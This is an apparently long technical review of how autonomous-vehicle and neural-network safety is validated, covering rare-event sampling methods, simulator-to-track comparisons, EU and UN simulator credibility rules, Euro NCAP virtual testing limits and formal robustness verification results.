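The squared error fell by a factor of about 108 for the first rocket, but by only 2.5 for the mountain car, a toy problem in which a neural network drives an underpowered car up a hill. The mountain car's failures form an oddly shaped region, and multilevel splitting did worse than plain sampling on this problem. The network had been formally verified for cars starting from rest, and the failures appeared when Sinha and colleagues added a small random starting speed.

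In the rocket problem, wind gusts could push a descending rocket off a landing pad with a radius of 15 metres. The engineers aimed for a failure rate below one in 100,000. Only neural bridge sampling showed with confidence that the first rocket's failure rate was too high.

The two racing networks drive from images on randomly generated tracks and have almost the same average score, 903 and 899. One has very bad runs about two and a half times as often as the other, a difference the average scores would have hidden. The estimates of these rates were rough, with typical errors of 48% and 35%. The racing game contains a renderer and provides no gradients, so the team trained a separate statistical model to approximate them. A camera-based driving system would have the same problem.

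### Traffic that becomes dangerous during the run

The methods so far choose the conditions, including each driver's style, before a run starts. A sampler can also intervene during a run, for example by making a car brake just as the ego vehicle gets close behind it. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) treats the surroundings as an adversary that learns which action at each step leads to failure. Each action has a weight, and the weight of the whole run is the product of these weights. On a small grid where a trained agent failed about four times in 1,000, the method took 552 runs on average to reach a stable estimate, compared with 19,306 for plain sampling.

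Such methods work less well on long runs. A few minutes of traffic involve thousands of decisions, and multiplying thousands of weights makes the estimate unstable, just as shifting hundreds of variables does. The learning program also gets little useful information, because almost nothing it does in quiet traffic affects whether a crash happens.

In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng and colleagues removed the moments that were not critical to safety from the training data and joined up the critical ones, so the program learned only from those. Simulated vehicles trained this way drive normally most of the time and make a dangerous manoeuvre only at a critical moment. The weights for normal driving equal 1, so they leave the product of the weights unchanged.

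The team tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks and simulated the surrounding traffic. They reported that the method made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The possible saving depends heavily on how rare the failures are. In the bell-curve example, importance sampling saves a factor of about 7,000 when failures begin at 4, but only about 200 when they begin at 3. Dense reinforcement learning therefore isn't necessarily thousands of times better than the 2018 method. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same car and scenario and include the cost of training.

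### Failures that the sampler never reaches

The bell-curve example also shows how importance sampling can badly underestimate the probability of failure. Suppose the system fails when *Z* is below −4 as well as when it is above 4. The true probability doubles to 6.3 in 100,000. A tester who knows only about the upper failures still moves the mean to 4 and draws 450 samples. The chance that any of them falls below −4 is less than one in a trillion. The tester reports 3.2 in 100,000 with an estimated relative error of about 10%, and sees nothing in the results to indicate that half the failure probability is missing.

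In theory the method is still correct on average. Once in trillions of attempts, a sample would land below −4 with a weight of at least 26 billion, and the resulting estimate would be far too high, offsetting the low estimates from the other attempts. But a tester who makes only one attempt will almost certainly get the low figure.

The error can be much worse than a factor of two. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that the same thing happens when the missed failures are more common than the ones the sampler targets. If the lower failures begin at −3, the true probability is about 44 times the reported one. For a car, the upper failures might be sudden cut-ins and the lower ones an unnoticed problem with glare.

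They also showed that automatic methods can fall into this trap. In a two-dimensional test problem with two separate groups of failures, the cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one group. It underestimated the failure probability by about half, although its reported relative error was usually below 5%. Multilevel splitting underestimated the probability by 30% to 40%. The cross-entropy method was accurate with a mixture of two bell curves, but choosing that mixture required knowing that two were needed.

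The 2018 results are consistent with a mild form of this problem. Across two driving policies with four thresholds each, seven of the eight cross-entropy estimates were lower than the corresponding plain estimates (for the lidar driver, the plain estimates from the larger sample). In two cases the gap was about 2.5 standard errors. The thresholds share the same runs, so the eight comparisons are not independent, and chance could explain the pattern. A sampler that seldom visits some of the failures would also be expected to produce it.

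If the tester knows where both groups of failures are, sampling around each one solves the problem. In the bell-curve example, drawing half the samples around 4 and half around −4 brings the number of runs needed back to about 450. Corso, Kim and colleagues apply the same idea to sequences of actions by training several samplers together. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, can represent many separate groups of failures. Delecki and colleagues (2024) use one in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling* and report covering more kinds of failure than earlier black-box methods. Neither approach is guaranteed to find every kind.

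Defensive importance sampling, another precaution, draws some of the samples from ordinary traffic. If a tenth of the samples come from there, no weight can exceed 10, which rules out the absurd estimates. But the tester could still take a long time to find the missing failures. In the bell-curve example, it would take about 320,000 samples on average to see one failure below −4.

A tester can also compare the method with plain sampling at a milder threshold, where plain sampling is practical. If the two disagree there, the method is probably missing something. Agreement is less informative, because a rare failure may have no milder versions. A car that does not react to a pedestrian at all may show no sign of trouble until the pedestrian is directly in its path.

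### An upper bound with a guarantee

Arief and colleagues responded with Deep-PrAE (Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation), which estimates a number that should be at least as large as the failure probability. Overestimating the risk may delay the release of a safe car, but that is much less dangerous than missing half the crashes.

The method depends on an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity. Engineers must describe situations using variables that each increase with severity, such as how hard the car in front brakes at successive moments. The assumption is that if a situation causes a failure, any situation at least as severe in every variable must also cause one. If the ego vehicle survives one pattern of braking, that single run therefore also rules out failure under every pattern that is no harder at any moment.

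In the first stage, the tester collects safe and failing runs by any method, including cross-entropy. Everything outside the boxes cleared by the safe runs counts as a possible failure. This region is larger than the true set of failures but contains all of it. Its jagged boundary makes sampling inefficient, so the method trains a neural network to learn a smoother one. It then adjusts the smoother boundary until everything the network classifies as safe lies inside the cleared boxes.

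In the second stage, the method finds the most likely situation in each part of the enlarged region. These situations are called dominating points, and in the two-tailed bell-curve example they are 4 and −4. The neural network is simple enough for an optimisation program to find all of them. Importance sampling from a mixture centred on these points then estimates the probability of the enlarged region. The tester chooses a margin and a confidence level, and the method guarantees, at that confidence level, that with enough samples the estimate will not fall below the true probability by more than the margin.

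In the two-dimensional problem where the single bell curve missed half the probability, Deep-PrAE used that method's samples for its first stage and still produced a valid upper bound. The team also tested Deep-PrAE on a simulated car following another for 60 seconds, with the leading car changing its acceleration every four seconds. Plain sampling found no crashes in 10,000 runs, whereas Deep-PrAE gave both an upper and a lower bound on the crash probability. In one version of the problem, using the raw boxes without the neural network gave much looser bounds and produced 5,644 dominating points, compared with 42 for Deep-PrAE.

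The car in that test was the rule-based Intelligent Driver Model, for which monotonicity is plausible, since harder braking by the vehicle ahead should make a crash more likely. The team checked the assumption by plotting failures for pairs of variables, using five of the 15. The plots support the assumption but do not prove it. Monotonicity is harder to assume for a camera-based network, which might fail when the sun is 20 degrees above the horizon but work at 10 and at 30. A safe run could then lead the method to label a box safe when it contains failures, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no guarantee for such systems, and suggest that engineers might be able to train a mapping to new variables that do satisfy the assumption.

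The guarantee also requires the tester to know the probability distribution of the inputs, so an error in the traffic model causes an error in the bound. The distribution must be light-tailed, meaning that probability falls very quickly as values become more extreme, as in a bell curve.

An upper bound is also a poor way to compare two cars, because the one with the lower bound may not be safer. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes a version without the enlarged region, which trains a network to recognise failures, finds the dominating points and estimates the failure probability directly. The paper reports that this method needed 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling for a relative error of 10%, and that the gain exceeded 600-fold when estimating a traffic-sign classifier's error rate. However, the estimate is no longer guaranteed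 to be an upper bound. If the network fails to recognise one kind of failure, the sampler may never sample it, and the estimate can again be too low without any warning.

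## Whether simulated results hold in the real world

Rare-event methods can estimate the probability of failure in a simulator to within 10%, but the real probability will be different if, for example, the simulated brakes are too strong or the simulated pedestrians are too easy to see.

### Where simulators go wrong

Simulation error has four main sources. Rendered sensor data may differ from what a real camera or lidar would record. The physics model may calculate braking, steering or the effect of a slope incorrectly. Simulated road users may behave differently from real ones. The driving software may run faster or slower on the test computer than in the car, so that its commands arrive at different times.

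Errors in simulated physics usually have proportionate effects. In the earlier cut-in example, an ego vehicle closing at 15 metres per second had 3.8 metres to spare. If the real brakes are 5% weaker than the simulated ones, it still has 2.8 metres. A tester can measure the brakes on a track and allow for the difference.

Errors in perception can be much more abrupt. If the real camera system detects the other car one second later than the simulated one did, the ego vehicle travels another 15 metres towards it before braking, and they collide. Nobody specifies which features a neural network should use, so it may rely on a texture that a rendered pedestrian lacks, even if the pedestrian looks right to a person. A rendered pedestrian can also stand out more clearly than a real one would at dusk. How realistic an image looks is therefore a poor guide to whether the network will respond to it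 correctly.

If a simulator is built from recorded drives, engineers can run the network on the original frames and on frames rendered from the same camera positions, then count the detections that change. This works only along the recorded path. Checking the view from the next lane would require a second drive in that lane, with similar light and traffic. A scene invented by a generative model has no original frames, so testers can compare only general statistics, such as how often the network misses cars at a given distance in real and generated video.

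### Perception-error models

Another approach avoids rendering images. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, argue that realistic images may be unnecessary as long as the simulated perception system makes mistakes in the same situations as the real one. A perception-error model takes facts the simulator already has, such as an object's distance and how much of it is hidden, and returns the probability that the real detector would detect it. The simulator then uses that probability to randomly mark the object as detected or missed, and passes the result to the planning software.

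Innes and Ramamoorthy built such a model for YOLO, a widely used object detector, which they had trained on street photographs from the public KITTI dataset. They matched about 37,500 labelled obstacles in the photographs with the detector's output, then trained a small neural network to predict from each obstacle's type, position, rotation and visibility whether YOLO had detected it. Leaving out the images also avoids a roughly tenfold increase in the computation needed for simulation.

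The model's predictions were only moderately good. Given one obstacle that YOLO had found and one that it had missed, the model assigned the higher detection probability to the one YOLO had found about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. KITTI's labels leave out some causes of detection failure, and Innes and Ramamoorthy mention time of day, weather and reflections from the road. Their model also learned only from obstacles that were really there, so it can't produce false detections, and testing with it could not reveal that a car brakes hard for a shadow.

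The study used the model to test automatic braking in the CARLA driving simulator. The car being tested followed another car at 70 km/h, starting 15 metres behind, until the car in front stopped abruptly. There were no crashes in 10,000 runs without importance sampling, and importance sampling gave an estimated crash probability of about 5 in 10¹⁵.

I would not trust that number, because the model bases each detection result only on the current situation, not on earlier results. The simulation draws a new result 20 times per second. Innes and Ramamoorthy give the example of a detector that is right 99% of the time, which would miss an obstacle for a full second with probability 0.01²⁰, or one in 10⁴⁰. But real misses tend to come in runs, since glare that hides a car in one frame is usually still there in the next. A better model would make each result depend on the previous ones, which requires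 training it on video instead of separate photographs.

### The same tests in simulation and on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran the same tests in a simulator and with a real car, a Lincoln MKZ controlled by version 3.5 of Baidu's Apollo. They ran the real tests on a track at GoMentum Station in Concord, California, and built a virtual copy of part of it from lidar scans and photographs.

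In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and then walks on. The tests varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. A test counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe.

The team chose seven of these tests for the track: two that had failed in simulation, three that had passed but had parameters close to those of failed tests, and two that had passed, as had the tests with similar parameters. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road, and the team repeated each test two to five times.

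| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 8 | 5 |
| Passed, but close to failures | 10 | 1 |
| Passed, surrounded by passes | 5 | 0 |

Two hand-picked tests that had failed in simulation produced unsafe runs on the track five times in eight (62.5%), including one in which the car hit the dummy. Tests that had passed in simulation also passed on the track in 93.3% of runs. The simulator did well at finding problems, because randomly chosen tests would have produced far fewer unsafe runs if unsafe situations were about as rare on the track as in the simulator.

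The results provide much less evidence about how far to trust a simulated pass. With one unsafe run in 15, the true share of unsafe runs could be as high as 32% at the usual 95% confidence level, and even that figure assumes that repeats of the same test are independent. Five safe runs out of five are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%.

Single runs could differ greatly from the simulation. In one test, the smallest distance to the dummy was 4.8 metres in the simulator and between 3.4 and 14.4 metres on the track. The simulator was usually too pessimistic, as the dummy had more room on the track in 17 of the 23 runs. But one test that passed in the simulator became unsafe on the track, where the distance was 1.9 metres instead of the simulated 5.9. Its simulated distance was the second largest of the seven tests, so a tester who looked only at distances would have ranked it among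 the safest. The team had marked it as marginal only because its parameters were close to those of failed tests.

Some of the variation came from the track equipment, because a person had to start the platform by hand when a countdown ended. To remove this effect, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs five more times each, using the actual timings. The real and simulated paths of the car were still 0.9 to 1.4 apart on average, on a scale that combines metres and seconds, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 between repeats of the same simulation. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope incorrectly. The team concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

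The differences between repeated runs reveal a timing problem. The simulator always gave the same output for the same inputs, so the variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

The team attributed four of the six unsafe track runs to planning failures in which Apollo switched between giving way to the pedestrian and going first. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Apollo relied on lidar and was a different system from the one Innes and Ramamoorthy tested, so their figures don't apply to it. Still, a one-second miss in 23 runs is hard to reconcile with a model that treats detection in each frame as independent of the other frames.

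The experiment checked rendering, physics and timing, but not pedestrian behaviour. The dummy moved as programmed, whereas a real pedestrian might have stepped back when the car crept forward. Only observations of real traffic, not track tests, can show whether simulated people behave like real ones.

### How much missed failures matter

Let *s* be the share of simulated runs that fail, *h* the share of those failures that would also happen in reality, and *m* the share of simulated passes that would fail in reality. The real failure rate is then

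*s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *m*.

A simulator can greatly understate the failure rate even if 99.99% of the runs it passes would also pass in reality. Suppose one simulated run in 100,000 fails, and every run that fails in simulation would also fail in reality. If one in 10,000 of the simulated passes would fail in reality, the real failure rate is about 11 in 100,000, eleven times the simulated rate.

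False alarms hardly affect this result. If only 62.5% of the simulated failures were real, as on the GoMentum track, the real failure rate would drop from 11 to 10.6 in 100,000. Simulated passes are so much more common than simulated failures that even a tiny error rate among the passes affects the real failure rate more than false alarms do.

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100,000 simulated passes would fail in reality, a tester would need about 300,000 matched real tests without a failure, by the formula for failure-free tests. Fremont and colleagues needed 10 to 15 minutes per run. At that rate, the tests would take six to nine years around the clock. Even then, the real failure rate could be twice the simulated one.

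A more basic objection is that when failures are very rare, comparing final results takes no fewer tests than testing the car itself. If those 300,000 situations were a random sample of traffic, nearly all of them would be simulated passes, and the same tests would show directly, without a simulator, that the car fails in fewer than one situation in 100,000.

A tester can reduce the number of tests needed by focusing on situations where the simulator is most likely to be wrong. If all the misses were in 1% of the passes, it would be enough to show a miss rate below one in 1,000 within that group, which takes about 3,000 tests. But someone has to justify the assumption that the other 99% contain no misses. The near miss at GoMentum shows how easily a tester could choose the wrong group.

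Engineers can also check each part of a simulator separately. A fleet records thousands of braking manoeuvres and millions of detections, which is enough data to measure errors in each part that would almost never show up as crashes. Engineers can then work out how those errors combine. This method is probably the only practical way to support claims about very rare failures, although it can miss faults in how two parts interact.

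Engineers can reuse a validated simulator for many versions of the driving software, which reduces the validation work per version. The validation of its brake and tyre models should still hold after a software update, but that of its rendering may not, because a retrained network can respond to different features of the image.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

Statisticians have methods for correcting a large, cheap and possibly biased set of results with a small, expensive and reliable one. Suppose a tester runs *n* situations both on the track and in the simulator, and *N* more in the simulator alone, all drawn from the same distribution. Let *Y* be the real result (1 for a failure and 0 for a pass) and *F* the simulated result. The estimated failure rate is

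(average of *F* over the *N* runs) + (average of *Y* − *F* over the *n* matched tests).

The first term is the failure rate in simulation, and the second corrects the simulator's bias. Suppose 2% of 100,000 simulated runs fail. In 500 matched tests, the real car fails 15 times (3%) and the simulated car 12 times (2.4%). The estimate is 2% + (3% − 2.4%) = 2.6%. This is lower than the 3% from the real tests alone because the simulated car failed more often in those 500 situations than in the full set of runs, which suggests they were harder than average.

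This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, in which the predictions come from a model and a small set of real measurements corrects them. The older method of control variates adds a weight *λ*:

(average of *Y*) − *λ* × (average of *F* over the *n* tests − average of *F* over the *N* runs).

With *λ* = 1, the two formulas are the same. A smaller weight relies less on the simulator. If *N* is very large and the tester chooses the best weight, the estimate's variance is 1 − *ρ*² times what it would be with the real tests alone, where *ρ* is the correlation between real and simulated results. A correlation of 0.9 cuts the number of real tests needed by 81%, but a correlation of 0.5 cuts it by only 25%. If real and simulated results have equal variance and their correlation is below 0.5, using *λ* = 1 gives a worse estimate than ignoring the simulator.

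The GoMentum results give a rough idea of how much simulation could reduce real testing. Across the 23 track runs, the correlation between simulated and real outcomes was about 0.61, which would reduce the number of real tests needed by 37%. For the smallest distance between car and pedestrian, the correlation was about 0.51, which would give a 27% reduction. These reductions are useful, but the team deliberately chose many tests that had failed in simulation, whereas only 2% of a random sample would fail. If simulated failures and passes were confirmed on the track at the same rates as in the experiment, the reduction for a random sample would be below 10%.

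The saving shrinks further as the simulator misses a larger share of real failures. For rare failures, *ρ*² is approximately the share of real failures that also appear in the simulator, multiplied by the share of simulated failures that are real. In the example where the real failure rate is eleven times the simulated one, the simulator finds only one in eleven real failures, so the method saves about 9% of the real tests.

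The estimate can also be badly wrong without any sign of it. If the true miss rate is one in 10,000, a set of 1,000 matched tests has a 90% chance of containing no misses. The correction is then at or near zero, so the estimate stays near the simulator's one in 100,000, with a very small reported error. Combined estimators are therefore better suited to frequent measurements, such as detection distance or hard braking, than to crashes.

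### What the EU requires of a simulator

A manufacturer seeking European Union approval for a driverless vehicle must show that its simulator is credible. The requirements are in Annex III, Part 4 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). They apply to the "virtual toolchain", meaning all the simulation tools and models that support the safety claim. The credibility assessment is supposed to define the limits within which the manufacturer may use the toolchain as evidence.

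Under the management requirements, the manufacturer must keep every version of the toolchain that produced data for approval and be able to trace each result to the version and set-up that produced it. It must also explain why it trusts the people who validate and use the simulator. The regulation bars the approval authority from substituting its own judgement of the team's expertise for the manufacturer's.

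The data requirements cover the simulator's inputs and outputs. The manufacturer has to document the data it used for validation, show that they cover the functions being simulated, and record how it adjusted the models to fit the data. If a model includes randomness, the manufacturer has to measure how much its results vary and be able to repeat a run exactly. Exact repetition would have been difficult with the toolchain at GoMentum, since identical tests of Apollo produced different paths.

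Verification means checking whether the software correctly implements the intended models. The manufacturer tests the code for errors, estimates numerical errors such as rounding, and varies the inputs to find which ones affect the results most.

Validation compares the simulator with reality. The manufacturer chooses measures such as detection rate, speed over time or the moment when braking begins. It can validate individual models, such as those for the camera or the brakes, or larger combinations up to the complete system. The authority reviews the documents and may run physical tests of its own. The regulation requires the validation scenarios to be sufficient for the toolchain to perform the same way in other scenarios. No finite set of tests can prove that it will, so in practice someone has to argue that the chosen scenarios are sufficient.

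The manufacturer then has to estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, the model parameters and the structure of the models, and calculate how it affects the results. Larger uncertainty calls for larger safety margins. The regulation also separates uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to ignorance, since more knowledge can reduce only the second. The effect of the uphill slope at GoMentum would be an example of ignorance, because measuring the road better could improve the model. The manufacturer records all this evidence in a "simulation handbook", which it gives to the authority and keeps up to date.

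The regulation sets no numerical threshold for accuracy. The manufacturer defines how closely simulation must match reality during its own analysis and has to justify that level for the purpose of the test. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), added rules for automated parking but left Part 4 unchanged.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre explained why in non-binding guidance edited by Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*. There are so many possible toolchains that setting meaningful measures and acceptance thresholds for all of them would be "practically impossible". Validation alone is also insufficient under the guidance, partly because real data for comparison are hard to obtain. The guidance therefore covers how the manufacturer built and managed the simulator as well as how closely the simulator matches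 reality. For management, it uses a 0-to-4 scale from NASA. Level 0 means the manufacturer has given insufficient or no evidence, level 1 means informal documentation, and level 2 means formally approved documentation.

The case against a universal threshold is sound, because a braking error that is harmless in a car park could be fatal on a motorway. Good management of a simulator is only indirect evidence of its accuracy, since a team could document every version of a simulator whose pedestrians are easier to detect than real ones. An authority that receives a handbook without a common threshold would benefit from asking the manufacturer what share of simulated passes might fail in reality and how it knows.

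### The UN rules and numerical limits

UN Regulation No. 185, adopted in June 2026, also relies more on a manufacturer's safety case and processes than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This description comes from session reports on the draft, published with the UN Economic Commission for Europe's proposal, *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

The UN experts also drafted a parallel Global Technical Regulation for countries with other certification systems, such as the United States. A proposed amendment to that text, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. The EU regulation already requires much the same. Under such a rule, a toolchain validated only for dry motorways could not support a claim about city streets in the rain. A note on the draft UN Regulation, the European Commission's *ADS* (2026),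 applies the same principle to assessors, who may use virtual tests to confirm a manufacturer's claims but should keep those tests within the toolchain's scope and capability.

Regulation No. 185 does not appear to have settled how accurate a toolchain must be. A British and European proposal based on it would allow virtual tests in place of physical ones in other UN vehicle regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the experts discussing that proposal still have to resolve credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins. If Regulation No. 185 contained numerical limits for these, the experts would presumably have a starting point. Official guidance on interpreting the ADS rules is also unfinished, and could be adopted in March 2027 according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

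Numerical limits are feasible for narrower tests. Euro NCAP, which publishes consumer safety ratings for cars, set some in *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025). A manufacturer submits simulated results for a grid of standard tests, and Euro NCAP repeats a random selection with a real car. When the car approaches another vehicle from behind, the simulated and real results may differ by up to 0.2 seconds in the timing of automatic braking and 1 metre per second in impact speed. The simulated and measured deceleration curves also need a similarity score of 0.5. Euro NCAP rejects the simulation evidence for any group of tests in which fewer than 75% of the repeated tests meet the criteria.

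Euro NCAP published these limits as provisional, and they apply to driver-assistance functions in a fixed set of manoeuvres. They also leave out perception errors, the hardest part of the problem. The protocol lets manufacturers assume "perfect perception", in which the simulated sensors reliably detect every object in their field of view once the real sensors would have classified it. A simulator could therefore meet every limit without modelling how the camera fails.

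## Evidence about the neural network itself

Besides simulating the whole car, engineers can study the neural network on its own. They can prove that it behaves correctly over a range of inputs, examine the data used to develop it, or add safeguards that run while the car is driving. These methods don't produce a crash rate, because the network is only one part of the car, but they can cover inputs that no simulated run included.

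### Proving that a label cannot change

Most proofs about image networks concern local robustness. Take an image *x* that the network labels correctly, and let every pixel change by up to *ε*. The network is robust at *x* if

label(*x*′) = label(*x*) for every *x*′ with |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* at every pixel *i*.

Even a small *ε* allows far more images than anyone could test one by one. Verification tools cover them all at once using bound propagation, which calculates the range of values each neuron can take, layer by layer.

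A network with one input and two neurons shows the method. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation called a rectified linear unit (ReLU):

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*), *h*₂ = max(0, 2*x* − 2), *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂.

Suppose the network labels an input "pedestrian" whenever *y* is above zero. At *x* = 1, *y* is 1, so the label is "pedestrian". With *ε* = 0.2, *h*₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and *h*₂ between 0 and 0.4, so *y* is at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and the label can't change.

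With *ε* = 0.5, *h*₁ can be as low as 0.5 and *h*₂ as high as 1, so the lower bound on *y* drops to −0.5. The proof fails even though the label is still safe, because the bound combines a value of *h*₁ that occurs only at *x* = 0.5 with a value of *h*₂ that occurs only at *x* = 1.5. Better tools bound each neuron with a straight line in *x* instead of a fixed number. Over this range *h*₂ is never more than *x* − 0.5, so *y* is at least *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5, and the proof succeeds.

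In larger networks even the lines can be too loose, so the tool splits the problem into cases. When *h*₂ is off, *y* = *x*, and when it is on, *y* = 2 − *x*. Each case is easy to check, and the second gives a counterexample. At *x* = 2.2 the output is −0.2, so the network is not robust for *ε* = 1.2. But the number of cases can double with every neuron.

### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

A proof about a network with 300 neurons could require checking 2³⁰⁰ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues nevertheless proved properties of networks of that size in *Reluplex* (2017). The networks came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the collision-avoidance system that Lee and colleagues stress-tested. The original design used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which 45 small networks could replace using less than three megabytes of memory. Each network takes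 in five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues pointed out that this can't rule out faults, because the inputs are continuous and the network could give a wrong answer between any two tested points.

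Their tool extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron into two cases only after five repairs have failed to settle it. Splitting about 10% of the neurons often tightened the bounds enough to settle all the rest.

For 42 of the networks, Reluplex proved two properties under which the advice is never "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead. The proofs took about 11 hours in total. A different property failed on 35 networks. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The failure was acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice. The mistake was therefore in the property, and formal proof doesn't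 remove the problem of specifying properties correctly.

The proofs also cover only the network's advice. Whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision depends on its sensors, how quickly it turns and what the other aircraft does, so simulation is still needed. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their results were not strict guarantees because of rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

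### What verification tools can handle now

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how current tools performed on thousands of such questions. These are some results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with splitting.

| Task | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
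|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Some of the same questions originally took days.

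The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is very large, but some of the questions about it allow only a single pixel to change, which makes them manageable. The vision transformers are tiny, but their attention mechanism is much harder to bound than a ReLU. The designers of the transformer benchmark also removed the questions that simple methods could settle, so the table doesn't show how often a proof would succeed on ordinary images.

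*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that VGG-16 was already the largest network in the previous year's competition. A driving model with ten billion parameters would be about 70 times larger.

Networks that are easier to verify can also be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one design trained on small photographs in ten classes. When it was trained to withstand changes of two brightness steps out of 255, it labelled 83.5% of test images correctly and was provably robust on 66.0%. When it was trained to withstand eight steps, those figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A pedestrian detector that was wrong on four images in ten would be useless, even with strong proofs about the other six.

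The tools make mistakes. In the main part of the competition, the organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. A tool called ACT claimed it had proved all 200 transformer questions, but the benchmark contains few known counterexamples that could expose a false claim, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. The runner-up, vibecheck, gave no incorrect answers, although its developers produced it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers' long-term goal is for each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

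### Changes that matter on a road

O'Kelly and colleagues objected that robustness proofs cover changes such as every pixel being two brightness steps too bright, whereas a car hits a pedestrian because she is in shadow, half hidden or far away. Increasing *ε*, the limit on how much each pixel may change, doesn't answer this objection, because an *ε* large enough to turn a daytime pedestrian into a night-time one would also allow images with no pedestrian at all, for which the label should change.

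One response is to vary a physical quantity instead of the pixels. The MetaRoom benchmark in the competition moves a camera through a scanned room and tests whether the network still recognises the object in view. The winning tool proved that it does in 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in six. But a typical movement is a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 20 metres per second covers in half a microsecond. The movements have to be tiny partly because the tool receives only the highest and lowest value of each pixel, and these ranges also include many images that no camera could record.

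Other benchmarks connect an image generator to the network, and tools must verify the two together. One generator draws the view from an aircraft moving along a taxiway, given the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The tool must prove that a steering network's output stays close to the output of a simple linear formula. Nine tools answered all 60 questions. Another generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead of a car, and the tool must check whether a second network estimates that distance correctly. The winner proved eight of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12.

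These proofs cover changes that a driver would recognise, but only in images that the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to produce images with low sun, the proof does not cover that condition. Somebody therefore has to show that the generator is realistic enough, which is the same credibility problem that simulators have.

For very simple systems, a proof can replace simulation. In one benchmark of control tasks with two to six variables, the goal is to determine whether a system that starts in a region labelled safe will always stay there. For a car in traffic, proofs are more useful as a supplement to simulation. If a tool has proved that a braking network always responds over some range of distances and speeds, testers can concentrate their simulated runs outside that range, as long as the perception system supplies the distances and speeds correctly.

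### Training and test data

Because a network's behaviour comes from its training data, assurance methods set requirements for the data as well as for the network. AMLAS, a published method for arguing that a learned component is safe, requires data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Engineers divide the operational design domain into combinations of conditions and check that each has enough examples. Four kinds of light, four of weather and five of road give 80 combinations. Detecting 300 pedestrians without a miss is enough, by the formula for failure-free tests, to support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%, so testing every combination to that standard requires 24,000 pedestrians. The pedestrians must be different people, because 300 video frames of one person amount to far fewer than 300 independent tests.

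Test data also have to come from the places where the system will work. Ladner and colleagues describe a traffic-sign network that got 96.5% of German signs right, but only 88.2% of Belgian signs and 81.5% of Chinese signs, even though the researchers had removed sign types that don't occur in the German data. A test set drawn from the same recordings as the training set would not have shown this drop.

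### Why neuron coverage lost favour

Software testers often measure what share of a program's code their tests have run. This doesn't help with a neural network, because almost any input runs all the code. *DeepXplore* (2017) instead proposed neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons whose output rises above a threshold in at least one test. High coverage seemed hard to reach at first, since all 10,000 test images in a standard set of handwritten digits together activated only 57.7% of the neurons in one network.

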